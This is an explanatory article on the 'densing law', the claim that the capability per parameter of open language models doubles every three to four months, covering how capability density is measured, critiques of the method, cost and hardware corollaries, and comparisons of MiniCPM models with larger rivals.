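# The densing law: the claim that language models' capability per parameter doubles every three to four months

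## What does the densing law claim, and where does it come from?

The densing law is the empirical claim that the best ratio of ability to number of parameters among openly available large language models grows exponentially, doubling every three to four months. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Chinese company ModelBest proposed it in December 2024. If they are right, a developer three or four months from now will need only half as many parameters to match the test scores of today's most efficient model.

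A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. A 7B model has seven billion. Models learn from text split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The first stage of training produces a base model, which developers may later tune to follow instructions. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They also fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss (how poorly it predicts a given text) from its parameter count and number of training tokens.

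Scaling laws have guided the field since about 2020, and most developers concluded from them that they should build bigger models. A scaling law relates models of different sizes that share one recipe, while the densing law describes how fast the recipes improve.

### The statement

In symbols, the claim is

$$\ln(\rho_{\max}) = A\,t + B$$

Here ρ_max is the highest capability density of any measured model up to a given date, t is the number of days since Meta released Llama-1 in February 2023, and A and B are constants the researchers fit to the data. A model's capability density is its effective parameter size divided by its actual number of parameters. The effective parameter size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to reach the same benchmark score. A 4B model that scores like a 12B reference model has a density of 3.

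Since the left side is a logarithm, a straight line means exponential growth, with a doubling time of ln 2 divided by A. In the team's 2024 fit, A was about 0.0073 per day, which gives a doubling time of 95 days.

A doubling means the same benchmark score from half the parameters. Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, gives a looser version, in which a model of half the size matches the current state of the art every few months. But the halving applies to models already at the maximum density for their time, and the model with the highest scores is often not the densest. The team's example is Llama-3.1-405B, one of the strongest open models of 2024. Its density fell short of the maximum because developers can rarely afford to optimise the training of so large a model. A much smaller model could therefore match it without any rise in maximum density.

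The law also describes only the highest capability per parameter reached so far. A mediocre new model doesn't change that maximum, so the law could hold for a year in which the average model didn't improve. The trend line covers only open base models, because the calculation needs a known parameter count and the team wanted to exclude the effects of later tuning.

No theory fixes the value of A. The authors credit the trend to the money and people flowing into the field, and expect it to last for "a considerable period". They also sketch a link to scaling laws. With ample training data, loss falls with parameter count N roughly as a·N^(−α), and they suggest that better data, algorithms and architectures raise α. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with their starting hypothesis that fully trained models of different sizes have the same density if they share a manufacturing process.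 If α rises, density grows with N, whereas equal density at every size would require α to stay constant while a falls. The sketch is therefore best read as an informal interpretation of the trend, and the evidence for the trend has to come from the measurements.

### From eight months to three and a half

ModelBest has also given a much longer doubling time for a similar measure. Its *端侧通用人工智能大模型发展趋势及技术解析* (2024), a set of slides on language models for phones and other devices, says that "knowledge density" doubled every eight months on average over the previous four years. The slides are dated only by year, but they mention a product release of 17 October, so they were written within about two months of the preprint, either before or after it.

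The slides illustrate the law with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and ModelBest's own MiniCPM, which could do as much by 2024 with 2.4 billion. That is a little over six halvings in four years, or one in just under eight months.

The preprint of 5 December 2024 covered 29 models and reported a headline doubling time of 3.3 months, or about 100 days. The fitted slope of 0.0073 gives a slightly shorter time, and the mismatch reappears in the chip arithmetic below. The first version used the term "capacity density", but a revision the next day changed it to "capability density", the term still in use.

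Density would grow about threefold a year if it doubled every eight months, and about twelvefold if it doubled every 3.3 months. Part of the difference could come from the periods covered, since the slides go back to 2020 and the preprint's main fit starts in 2023. But the team also estimated the growth rate for the years before 2023, and even that slower rate doubles density in under five months, so averaging the two periods can't produce eight months. The rest of the difference must come from how density is measured. On the slides, ModelBest divides capability by the number of parameters used in computation, with no reference model, and the GPT-3 example counts only the reduction in size. If MiniCPM also scored higher than GPT-3, the example leaves out that part of the gain.

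*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the journal version, "Densing Law of LLMs", as the cover article of its 20 November 2025 issue. According to Tsinghua University, it covers 51 open models from February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. That is about elevenfold growth a year, only slightly slower than the estimate from the earlier, smaller sample.

Xiao Chaojun, a postdoctoral researcher in Tsinghua's computer science department, is the first author, and Han Xu, Liu Zhiyuan and Sun Maosong are the corresponding authors. The university describes the work as a collaboration with OpenBMB, an open-source community founded by ModelBest and Tsinghua's natural language processing laboratory. ModelBest's website presents a "Modelbest Law", with the 3.3-month figure, alongside Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every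 two years. The company makes small models for phones, cars and computers, and it gains if customers believe that small models will soon do the work of large ones, so measurements by outsiders matter more than usual.

### Cheaper output

"Densing Law of LLMs" first concludes that running a model gets cheaper. A model with half the parameters needs roughly half the computation for each token, so the cost of a fixed level of ability should fall as density rises. As evidence, the paper charts the cheapest commercial models that outscored GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022, and by August 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.075, a 266.7-fold drop that amounts to the price halving every 2.6 months. Prices fell faster than density rose, and the paper attributes the difference to better software for serving models.

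Price is weak evidence about parameter count, though. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash are closed models of undisclosed size, so outsiders can't calculate their density. A seller can also cut the price of an unchanged model by accepting a lower profit margin, moving to newer chips or handling requests more efficiently. And a large model can be inexpensive to run if it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters.

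Much besides density affects the price series. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, recorded the lowest price for matching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. That price fell from the same $20 to $0.07 in October 2024, halving every 2.7 months, which is close to the team's figure. But a tenfold drop came in a single step in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2, a little over three months after GPT-3.5. Without that step, the halving time is almost four months.

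Competition affected prices at the other end of the series. Du finds a break in token prices in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens and started a price war. The analysis uses only 16 prices from before the break and 44 from after, but the timing makes it harder to treat the $0.075 price of August 2024 as evidence about model size.

Epoch AI also found that the rate depends heavily on the level of ability chosen. Across six benchmarks, in data to early 2025, the price of reaching a given milestone fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the milestone. Elevenfold annual growth in density falls within that range, but the range is so wide that many other rates would too.

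Later data suggest a slower fall. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They counted the total cost because newer "reasoning" models write long chains of intermediate text, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low. For the models that offered the best score for the money, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The yearly fall was 31-fold for the top group on a set of hard science questions and only 1.7-fold for the bottom group. GPT-3.5 belongs near the bottom, where a price takes well over a year to halve.

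The same study separates the causes, which the densing team did not attempt. Gundlach and colleagues first looked only at open models, where any company can offer the same model and margins should be slim. Then they removed the effect of falling hardware prices. The remaining improvement was a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better training data and mixture-of-experts designs. At that rate, doubling takes seven and a half months, about twice as long as under the densing law. The uncertainty is wide, but the upper ends of their 90 per cent intervals, 6.8 and 7.9, are still below the densing law's yearly factor of eleven.

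This comparison weakens the 266.7-fold price drop as support for the law, because much of that drop has other explanations and nobody can tell from prices alone how much came from models needing fewer parameters. It does not refute the law itself. If a model half the size writes twice as much text to reach an answer, density has doubled but the answer costs the same.

### Larger models on the same chip

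The second consequence combines the densing law with progress in hardware. The authors take from earlier work an estimate that the computing power one can buy for a fixed sum doubles every 2.1 years, or 767 days. Exponential growth rates add, so the combined doubling time T satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{T_{\text{density}}} + \frac{1}{T_{\text{chip}}}$$

With doubling times of 99 days (3.3 months) for density and 767 days for chips, T is 88 days. The authors describe this as the time it takes for the effective size of the largest model that a chip of a given price can run to double. The 95 days from the fitted slope would give 84 or 85, so they evidently used the 99-day figure. The journal's figure of 3.5 months gives about 94 days.

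Nearly all of this combined growth comes from density. Gundlach and colleagues use a more recent estimate of hardware gains, around 30 per cent a year, or a doubling in about 2.6 years. Using that instead of 2.1 years adds only two or three days to the combined doubling time. Using the eight months on ModelBest's slides for density, instead of 3.5 months, lengthens it to half a year. The corollary therefore depends almost entirely on the densing law and is hardly a separate prediction.

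It also treats computing power as the only limit on what a chip can run. Du lists memory bandwidth and energy alongside computation as factors in the cost of running a model, and on a phone either one can become the limit before computing power does. Still, this is the corollary that matters most to a maker of on-device models, and Tsinghua University infers from it a "tremendous potential" for phones and similar hardware.

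### Faster growth after ChatGPT

The paper also reports that density began to grow faster after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The fitted slope A rose from 0.0048 for models released between GPT-3 and ChatGPT to 0.0073 for later ones, so the doubling time fell from 144 days to 95. The paper attributes this to increased investment and to good open models of a few billion parameters, which let many more groups do research on modest hardware.

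Both reasons are plausible, but the measurement is the weakest of the four. It uses MMLU alone, because most open models from before Llama-1 do too badly on the team's other benchmarks to yield a meaningful figure. Early models did not score far above chance on MMLU either. Random guessing earns 25 per cent on its four-option questions, and GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in Epoch AI's records. Near chance, a small difference in score can produce a large difference in effective size, and the earlier slope depends on such scores. MMLU also became a standard benchmark during these years, so some of the later gain may come from developers tuning their training data towards it. The team warns that some models have inflated scores for this reason.

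### Density as a goal

If a model of equal ability and half the size will appear in about three months, a developer who spends heavily on a model has little time to earn the money back. The authors therefore conclude that developers should aim for "density-optimal" training, which means looking for methods that raise ability per parameter rather than pursuing higher scores or longer training runs for their own sake. Compressing a finished large model is not a reliable way to raise density, since most of the compressed models they measured had a lower density than the originals.

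This advice is in some tension with the authors' explanation of the trend. They attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data, citing the step from Llama-1, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, to Llama-3, trained on 15 trillion. Yet they also warn that simply enlarging the training data makes development slower and more expensive. Longer training has been one of the main ways to raise density so far, so a developer who follows the warning gives up part of what produced the trend.

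The market has not followed the advice either, at least at the top. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. Du, using prices up to March 2026, sees no clear decline among the most expensive models. Buyers evidently still pay for the highest score, however many parameters that takes. Density is the better target for a developer whose model has to fit on a phone, or who expects to serve very many cheap requests, which fairly describes ModelBest's own business.

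## How is capability density measured?

A model's capability density is its effective parameter size divided by its actual parameter count, which developers publish for open models. The effective parameter size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match the model's score. Training reference models of every size until one matched would be too expensive, so the team trained a handful of very small models, fitted curves to the results, and used the curves to calculate the size needed.

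### Two curves and their inverses

The first curve links size to loss. The team trained six reference models of 0.005B to 0.8B parameters on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, using the text corpus behind MiniCPM-3, one of its own model families. It then measured their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions and fitted

$$L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other four letters on the right are constants. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the training text grows.

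The second curve links loss to score. Models with under a billion parameters get few hard questions right, so here the team used larger and better-trained ones: MiniCPM-3 models of 0.5B to tens of billions of parameters, along with copies saved partway through training. As loss falls, scores rise along an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which can be written as

$$S = d + \frac{c}{1 + e^{\gamma(L - l)}}$$

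The constant d is roughly the score from guessing, c is the most a model can add to that, l is the loss at the halfway point, and γ sets the steepness. This step assumes that two models with the same loss get the same score, whatever their size. To check this, the team fitted the curve on models below 4B parameters and used it to predict the scores of two models with tens of billions. The predictions were good, but the larger models were trained on different text from the reference models, so the check provides little evidence about whether the first curve holds at that size.

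To find a model's effective size, the team runs both curves backwards. The sigmoid turns the model's score into a loss:

$$L = l + \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left(\frac{c}{S-d} - 1\right)$$

The first curve then turns that loss into a parameter count, with D fixed at one trillion tokens (written D₀):

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{L - bD_0^{-\beta}}{a}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

A model's capability density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual parameter count. Researchers at Tsinghua University use a reference model trained on one trillion tokens as the baseline for other models, so its density is 1 by definition.

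The scores come from five benchmarks. MMLU is the multiple-choice test described above, BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, MATH consists of competition math problems, and HumanEval and MBPP test the ability to write short computer programs. Where possible, the team took scores from the model developers' technical reports. This saved a great deal of testing, but developers choose their own prompts and have an incentive to publish their best result.

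The team measured only base models, with simple prompts, partly because instruction-tuning data may resemble the test questions. This precaution is less effective than it used to be because many developers now mix such data into pre-training. The preprint leaves the error from this form of contamination to future work.

### A worked example

Invented constants are enough to show how the calculation behaves. Let N be in billions and D be fixed at one trillion tokens, and suppose the two curves are

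$$L = 0.6N^{-0.3} + 0.4 \qquad S = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{10(L-0.7)}}$$

A 7B model scores 84.2 per cent. The second curve gives that score at a loss of 0.568. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.168, and 0.6N^(−0.3) equals 0.168 when N is about 70. The model therefore has an effective size of 70B and a density of 10. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Score of the 7B model | Loss | Effective size | Density |
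|---|---|---|---|
| 56.1% | 0.735 | 7B | 1 |
| 73.3% | 0.641 | 21B | 3 |
| 84.2% | 0.568 | 70B | 10 |
| 91.1% | 0.500 | 390B | 56 |
| 94.3% | 0.450 | 3,960B | 565 |

Raising the density from 1 to 3 takes a gain of 17 percentage points, but near the bottom of the table, a gain of about three points multiplies the density by ten.

The cause is the 0.4, which stands for the term bD₀^(−β). A reference model limited to one trillion tokens can't get below that loss, however many parameters it has. As a measured model's loss falls towards 0.4, a reference model needs more and more parameters to match it, so the effective size goes to infinity. In the example this happens at a score of 96.4 per cent, above which the effective size is undefined.

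Small errors in the score cause larger errors in the effective size in the same way. One extra percentage point raises the effective size by about 18 per cent if the model started at 84.2, by about 60 per cent if it started at 91.1, and almost sixfold if it started at 94.3. A different prompt or a few leaked questions could easily change a score by one point.

The models in the preprint were far from the extreme rows of the table. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1, and the densest recent models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B, reached about 3. But if density doubles every three or four months, it will soon leave the safe part of the table. "Densing Law of LLMs" says that researchers will have to keep replacing the benchmarks because models will soon do well on the current ones. New benchmarks would bring scores back down to the middle of the sigmoid, but the trend line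 would then rest on different tests before and after each replacement.

### The line through the record-setters

"Densing Law of LLMs" plots each model's density on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line to the models that set a new density record.

The doubling times of 99 and 95 days differ because the preprint contains two sets of figures for this fit. The 99-day figure corresponds to a slope of about 0.007 and an R² (the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for) of about 0.93. The 95-day figure corresponds to a slope of 0.0073 and an R² of 0.912. Rounding could explain the difference in slope but not in R², so these look like separate fits. The four-day difference is too small to matter for the claim.

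The high R² is less impressive than it looks, because a series of records can only rise, and almost any series that only rises will lie fairly close to some upward line. Records also rise when nothing improves. Suppose the logarithms of the densities of 29 models, the number in the preprint, were drawn at random from one unchanging bell curve. On average, the highest of the 29 would be two standard deviations above the first. If one standard deviation were a factor of two in density, the record would have grown fourfold by chance.

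Luck of that kind can't explain the whole trend, since the measured record rose more than thirtyfold, from below 0.1 to about 3. It could account for some of the slope, though, especially if developers release more models each year, because more attempts mean more records. An average over all the models released in a given period would be less affected by luck, but it wouldn't measure what the law describes.

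### How far the reference curve stretches

Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, call the densing result "suspicious for many reasons". They object that the densing team calibrated it with tiny in-house models, didn't control for obvious confounding factors and used "statistical tricks" to make the result look more significant. They make these points in a footnote and don't say which tricks they mean, so the last objection is hard to assess.

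Effective sizes can lie far beyond the reference models used to fit the curve, the largest of which has 0.8B parameters. MiniCPM-3-4B, at a density of 3, has an effective size of 12B, which is 15 times as large. Gemma-2-9B has an effective size of 27B, which is 34 times as large. The calculation also assumes, by convention, that reference models are trained on one trillion tokens. That is more than 20 times the longest training run in the fit, in which the 0.8B model saw 48 billion tokens, or 60 per parameter. Training a 12B reference model on one trillion tokens would therefore take about 300 times as much computation as training the 0.8B model did.

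Extrapolating that far may be possible. Other researchers have predicted the loss of language models trained with over 300 times the computation of the models in their fit, but they managed only a 20-fold extrapolation for average benchmark error. The densing calculation needs benchmark scores as well as loss. The team hasn't reported training a 12B or 27B reference model to check its predictions.

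The authors answer that density is a relative measure for comparing models, and that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. The first point is right within limits. If the reference recipe were half as efficient at every size, every density would double, but the growth rate would stay the same.

But the rate depends directly on the exponent α, which was fitted to the six small models. The formula for effective size has an exponent of −1/α, so for measured models of equal size, the doubling time is proportional to α, other things being equal. If the true α were a tenth lower than the fitted value, the doubling time would be a tenth shorter. The effect on a single model's effective size can be larger. In the worked example, lowering α from 0.3 to 0.27 raises the effective size of the model that scores 91.1 per cent from 390B to about 760B.

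The choice of benchmarks may matter even more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found no detectable gain per parameter over time on questions about obscure facts. None of the densing law team's five benchmarks tests only this kind of recall.

### More training text

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers post, pointed out that a reference model trained on only one trillion tokens, however large, will have difficulty matching a model trained on 18 trillion. The commenter expected the problem to worsen as training sets grew to perhaps 250 trillion tokens by 2026 or 2027, possibly by repeating the same text.

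A common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, one trillion tokens suit a model of about 50B parameters. A larger reference model trained on the same tokens has too little text for its size, and the extra parameters do not make up for much of the shortfall.

If the 0.4 in the worked example shrinks with training text as 0.4D^(−0.3), with D in trillions of tokens, a 7B model trained with exactly the reference recipe has a density of 1 at one trillion tokens. Its density is 1.5 at 1.4 trillion, the amount Meta used for Llama-1, and 38 at the 15 trillion used for Llama-3. A 28B model trained on 15 trillion tokens has no finite effective size. The invented constants clearly exaggerate the effect, since real models in the preprint reached a density of only around 3. But whatever the constants, density under the team's formula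 rises whenever a developer trains the same model on more of the same text.

This is another problem for the team's starting hypothesis that fully trained models have equal density. In the example, the 7B and 28B models share a recipe and a training set, but their densities are very different. The hypothesis could still hold if "fully trained" always meant trained on one trillion tokens, but hardly any developer still stops there.

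It also changes what a doubling means. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so going from 1.4 to 15 trillion tokens at a fixed size takes almost eleven times as much computation. Sturgeon and Chan ask whether the densing law could result from developers using more and more computation to train small models. To the extent that it does, developers are accepting more expensive training in exchange for models that are cheaper to run. That can be well worth it for a model with millions of users, but it isn't the same as finding a better way to train.

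Longer training can't be the whole explanation. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than the reference convention allows, yet its density was below 0.1. By the team's calculation, a reference model with less text and less than a tenth of the parameters would have matched it, so something other than the amount of text must account for that gap. Better data is one possible explanation, since Meta cleaned Llama-3's text carefully. Training data that resembles the benchmarks would also raise scores, and density alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

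A fairer measure of progress in recipes would hold training computation constant, or at least compare each model with a reference model trained on the same number of tokens. The second option only requires replacing one trillion in the formula with the model's own D. It would also remove much of the problem near the floor, because the floor would drop as training sets grew.

### Which parameters count?

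Parameter count is an awkward unit for mixture-of-experts models because they use only some of their parameters for each token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) describes Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5B parameters in total, uses 0.8B of them per token, and performs about as well as an ordinary 6.1B model. If the ordinary model has a density of 1, Ling-mini-beta has a density of 0.35 based on total parameters and 7.6 based on active parameters. At 3.5 months per doubling, this 22-fold difference is equivalent to over 15 months of progress.

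Neither the total nor the active parameter count is clearly the right measure of a mixture-of-experts model's size. Epoch AI found that such a model costs less to run than an ordinary model with the same total count, but more than one with the same active count. The total count seems to matter more for knowledge. It predicted factual recall better than the active count did in Li's data, although Sturgeon and Chan attribute part of this advantage to the narrow range of active counts among the models tested.

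Parameter count doesn't measure memory use either. Latent Space's *Death of Params*, a newsletter issue from August 2026, reports that the company Unsloth compressed the 27B model Qwen3.8 by storing its parameters in far fewer bits. The smallest version runs in 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 54 for the 16-bit original, and keeps about 77 per cent of the accuracy. Its density is lower because it scores lower with the same number of parameters, even though it fits on much cheaper hardware.

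Training after the base model also complicates the measurement. Jie Tang, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, argues in the same issue that a parameter count means little without knowing how much data the developer has, where the computation goes, and who will run the model under what conditions. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reportedly uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its gains came from about a month of extra reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. A measure restricted to base models would give both versions the same density.

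The team says it excluded such training because tuning adds too many other influences, such as the quality of human annotations, and because nobody has yet established a scaling law for tuned models. Both are fair reasons for keeping the measurement simple. But because the measurement excludes tuning and ignores the time a model spends reasoning before it answers, the densing law covers a shrinking part of what makes current models good.

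"Densing Law of LLMs" largely agrees with its critics about reasoning. It proposes that density should eventually become the ratio of effective to actual inference computation, meaning the arithmetic a model performs while answering. A small model that writes ten pages to reach an answer would then lose the advantage it has under the present definition, and only the parameters that a mixture-of-experts model uses would count. The new measure would be more useful for data centres than for phones. Ling-mini-beta would count as a model of 0.8 billion parameters, but a phone would still have to store all 17.5 billion.

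## What do the MiniCPM models and other small models show?

The main example in *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) is MiniCPM-2.4B, which ModelBest and Tsinghua University released on 1 February 2024. According to the paper, it has only 35 per cent as many parameters as Mistral-7B, which Mistral released on 27 September 2023, but performs as well or better.

In *MiniCPM*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) tested both models themselves. Mistral's developers had already published their own results in *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023). Besides the benchmarks described above, the table includes HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), GSM8K (school maths problems) and CMMLU (a Chinese counterpart of MMLU).

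| Test | MiniCPM-2.4B | Mistral-7B, MiniCPM team's test | Mistral-7B, Mistral's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.5 | 62.7 | 60.1 |
| BBH | 36.9 | 41.1 | – |
| HellaSwag | 68.3 | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| HumanEval | 50.0 | 27.4 | 30.5 |
| MBPP | 47.3 | 45.2 | 47.5 |
| GSM8K | 53.8 | 33.1 | 52.2 |
| MATH | 10.2 | 5.0 | 13.1 |
| CMMLU | 51.1 | 43.0 | – |

Hu and colleagues on the MiniCPM team compared MiniCPM with Mistral on eleven tests, and MiniCPM averages 52.3 to Mistral's 49.0. MiniCPM leads on code, maths and Chinese but trails on general knowledge, reasoning and common sense.

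MiniCPM's lead over Mistral depends on which scores and tests are counted. Mistral's developers report much higher maths scores, partly because they let the model answer each question four or eight times and counted the most common answer. Using their scores for the two maths tests raises Mistral's average on the nine English tests from 50.0 to 53.0, just above MiniCPM's 52.6. On the five benchmarks used for the densing law, MiniCPM leads by an average of 3.3 points, but Mistral leads by 1.5 points if HumanEval is excluded.

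The two models were also trained differently, since Hu and colleagues tuned MiniCPM on about six billion tokens of instruction data before testing it, while the Mistral-7B in the table is a base model. MiniCPM's English average is 0.2 points lower than that of a tuned version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. MiniCPM can fairly be described as roughly equal to Mistral-7B, with different strengths, but not as "superior".

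Jiang and colleagues at Mistral had made a similar calculation. They estimated that a Llama 2 model would have to be more than three times the size of Mistral-7B to match it on reasoning, comprehension and MMLU, but only 1.9 times the size to match it on factual knowledge. They suggest the gap arises because a small model has less room to store facts. A single density figure doesn't show this difference between abilities.

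### Counting the parameters

MiniCPM has 2.4 billion parameters without its embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in its vocabulary, and 2.7 billion with them. Mistral's counts, calculated from its published architecture, are 6.98 billion without embeddings and 7.24 billion with them. The ratio of MiniCPM's size to Mistral's is therefore 0.34 without embeddings and 0.37 with them.

The two releases were 127 days apart. With a doubling time of 95 days, the law predicts a parameter ratio of 2^(−127/95), or 0.40. The actual improvement was slightly faster than that, with an implied doubling time of 82 days excluding embedding parameters and 89 days including them.

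This agreement is weak evidence, because the authors chose the pair and the result depends on the two models being exactly equal in capability. If MiniCPM instead matched a 5B model of Mistral's kind, the doubling time would be about 120 days, excluding embedding parameters. The scores above aren't precise enough to rule that out.

### How MiniCPM was trained

Hu and colleagues credit much of the result to how they set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Under the usual "cosine" schedule, the rate falls gradually to a minimum at a point that developers have to choose in advance. Hu and colleagues instead use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the rate rises briefly, stays high for most of training and then drops over roughly the last tenth. Loss falls sharply during that drop, to the level a cosine schedule reaches or lower.

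The schedule makes long training easier because developers can resume from the copy saved before the drop. In one experiment, a model of 0.036B parameters matched one of 0.17B after about four times as much training computation. Given the difference in size, the smaller model must have been trained on about 19 times as much text. Density rose almost fivefold, but only because the team used more computation for training. MiniCPM-2.4B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 460 per parameter.

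The team also saved its best data for the final stage. To test this, it finished training a partly trained 2.4B model in two ways, once with ordinary text and once with high-quality and instruction data mixed in. Both versions then had the same four billion tokens of tuning. The better data raised MMLU from 44.6 to 50.9, GSM8K from 27.7 to 42.3 and the Chinese test C-Eval from 40.0 to 52.6, though MATH hardly changed. In a similar experiment with a 1.2B model, doubling the later tuning from six to twelve billion tokens made almost no difference, so the timing of the data seems to matter.

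A higher score at the same size is a gain in density by definition. But the data used late in training included programming exercises from the website LeetCode and school textbooks with questions, and MiniCPM's largest leads over Mistral are in code and school maths. These leads may reflect real skill, practice for the test, or both. Xiao and colleagues leave tuned models out of their trend partly to avoid this problem, but their team's recipe puts tuning data into pre-training.

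### The later models

The evidence for most claims about later MiniCPM models comes from the developers' own tests. The only independent result below comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models.

| Model | Parameters | Larger models it reportedly matches or beats | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B (September 2024) | 4B | GLM-4-9B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | 15 tests, reported by OpenBMB |
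| MiniCPM4-8B (June 2025) | 8B | Gemma-3-12B, Phi-4-14B | 8 tests, run by the MiniCPM team |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 (2025) | 8B | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro (sizes undisclosed) | 8 vision tests, reported by OpenBMB |
| MiniCPM5-2B (September 2026) | 2.5B | Gemma-4-12B | Artificial Analysis's index |
| MiniCPM-V 4.7 (October 2026) | 35B (3B active), and 1B | None; compared with Qwen models of similar size | Overall scores, reported by ModelBest |

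OpenBMB's model card *MiniCPM3-4B-GPTQ-Int4* gives MiniCPM3-4B an average of 66.3 across fifteen tests, against 65.0 for GLM-4-9B and 57.9 for Gemma-2-9B. MiniCPM3-4B has the lowest MMLU score of the seven models listed. Four of the tests are in Chinese, and another, on which Gemma scores only 19.2, measures whether a model can call software functions. Without those five, MiniCPM's lead over Gemma shrinks from 8.4 points to 3.2, which is still a good result for a model less than half the size. The card doesn't give the number of training tokens.

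MiniCPM4-8B's lead over other models depends even more on Chinese tests. *MiniCPM4* (2025) reports an average of 81.1 for the model, against 78.5 for Microsoft's Phi-4-14B and 76.1 for Google's Gemma-3-12B. On the six tests that aren't in Chinese, Phi-4 leads MiniCPM4 by 82.7 to 81.2, and Gemma-3 is only half a point behind MiniCPM4. The smallest model in the family is better evidence of greater density. MiniCPM4-0.5B averages 48.8 on those six tests, against 46.9 for Gemma-3-1B, which has twice as many parameters.

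The vision models provide less evidence about density, and the densing law covers only language models anyway. *MiniCPM-V* (2024) is subtitled "A GPT-4V Level MLLM on Your Phone", but OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4V's size, so nobody can compare the two models' parameter counts. According to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, that later model is built on Qwen3-8B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so most of its parameters began as another company's work.

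Independent evidence for MiniCPM5-2B is stronger. 智东西's *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 23 points, more than Gemma-4-12B and the most for any open model under 4B. *OpenBMB releases MiniCPM5-2B* (van Weelie, 2026) gives the model's exact size as 2.52 billion parameters, which makes Gemma about 4.8 times as large, rather than the roughly six times 智东西 reports. On OpenBMB's own 34 benchmarks, MiniCPM5-2B averages 53.9, against 51.1 for Qwen3.5-4B.

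The result still doesn't measure density as the team defines it, because Artificial Analysis tested finished models and the law covers base models. MiniCPM5-2B had extensive reinforcement learning, and its clearest lead is on tests of multi-step tasks, where it scores 20 and similar-sized models score below 10, so the result doesn't show whether its base model is unusually dense. OpenBMB has published the training data and recipe, so outsiders can investigate. The model has no separate technical report, but OpenBMB told Alice39s in *Tech report link incorrectly points to CPM-4* that the training largely follows MiniCPM4's, with changes to the data and post-training.

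### Fewer parameters, less text or faster running

Density rises when models reach the same score with fewer parameters, or a higher score with the same number. Some of MiniCPM4's best-known results are other kinds of gains, though they are easy to mistake for support for the law.

MiniCPM4-8B and Qwen3-8B have the same number of parameters and almost the same average score, 81.1 and 80.6, so their densities should be nearly equal. MiniCPM4 was trained on about 8 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion, but the density formula doesn't account for this difference. A measure that compared each model with a reference model trained on the same number of tokens would rank MiniCPM4 well above Qwen3.

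The team attributes the saving mainly to data filtering. To judge a batch of text, it trains a nearly finished 1B model on ten billion more tokens and measures how much the model improves. The batch supplies 30 per cent of those tokens. This takes about 110 hours of GPU time, compared with 1,200 for training a new model on 100 billion tokens. The team then uses the best batches as examples to train a small, fast classifier, which sorts the rest of the web text. In the team's comparison, training on the filtered English text gave an average score of 45.9, against 42.3 for the unfiltered set and 44.6 for an existing filtered version.

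Filtering text can also raise density if developers use the better text to improve the score rather than to shorten training. However, if they choose text by how much it improves a model's results, they may end up with text that suits particular tests.

MiniCPM4's speed comes partly from sparse attention. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one, which becomes slow in long documents. MiniCPM4 divides the earlier text into blocks, estimates which are relevant and compares the new token only with those, along with the opening and the most recent text. In a document of 128,000 tokens, it compares each new token with about 6,000 others. With this and other software improvements, it generates text about seven times as fast as Qwen3-8B on a chip used in cars and robots.

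None of this removes any parameters. In the later MiniCPM4.1, sparse attention lowered the average score on reasoning tests by less than a point, so it made the model slightly less dense by the team's measure. On a phone, the extra speed is probably worth that loss.

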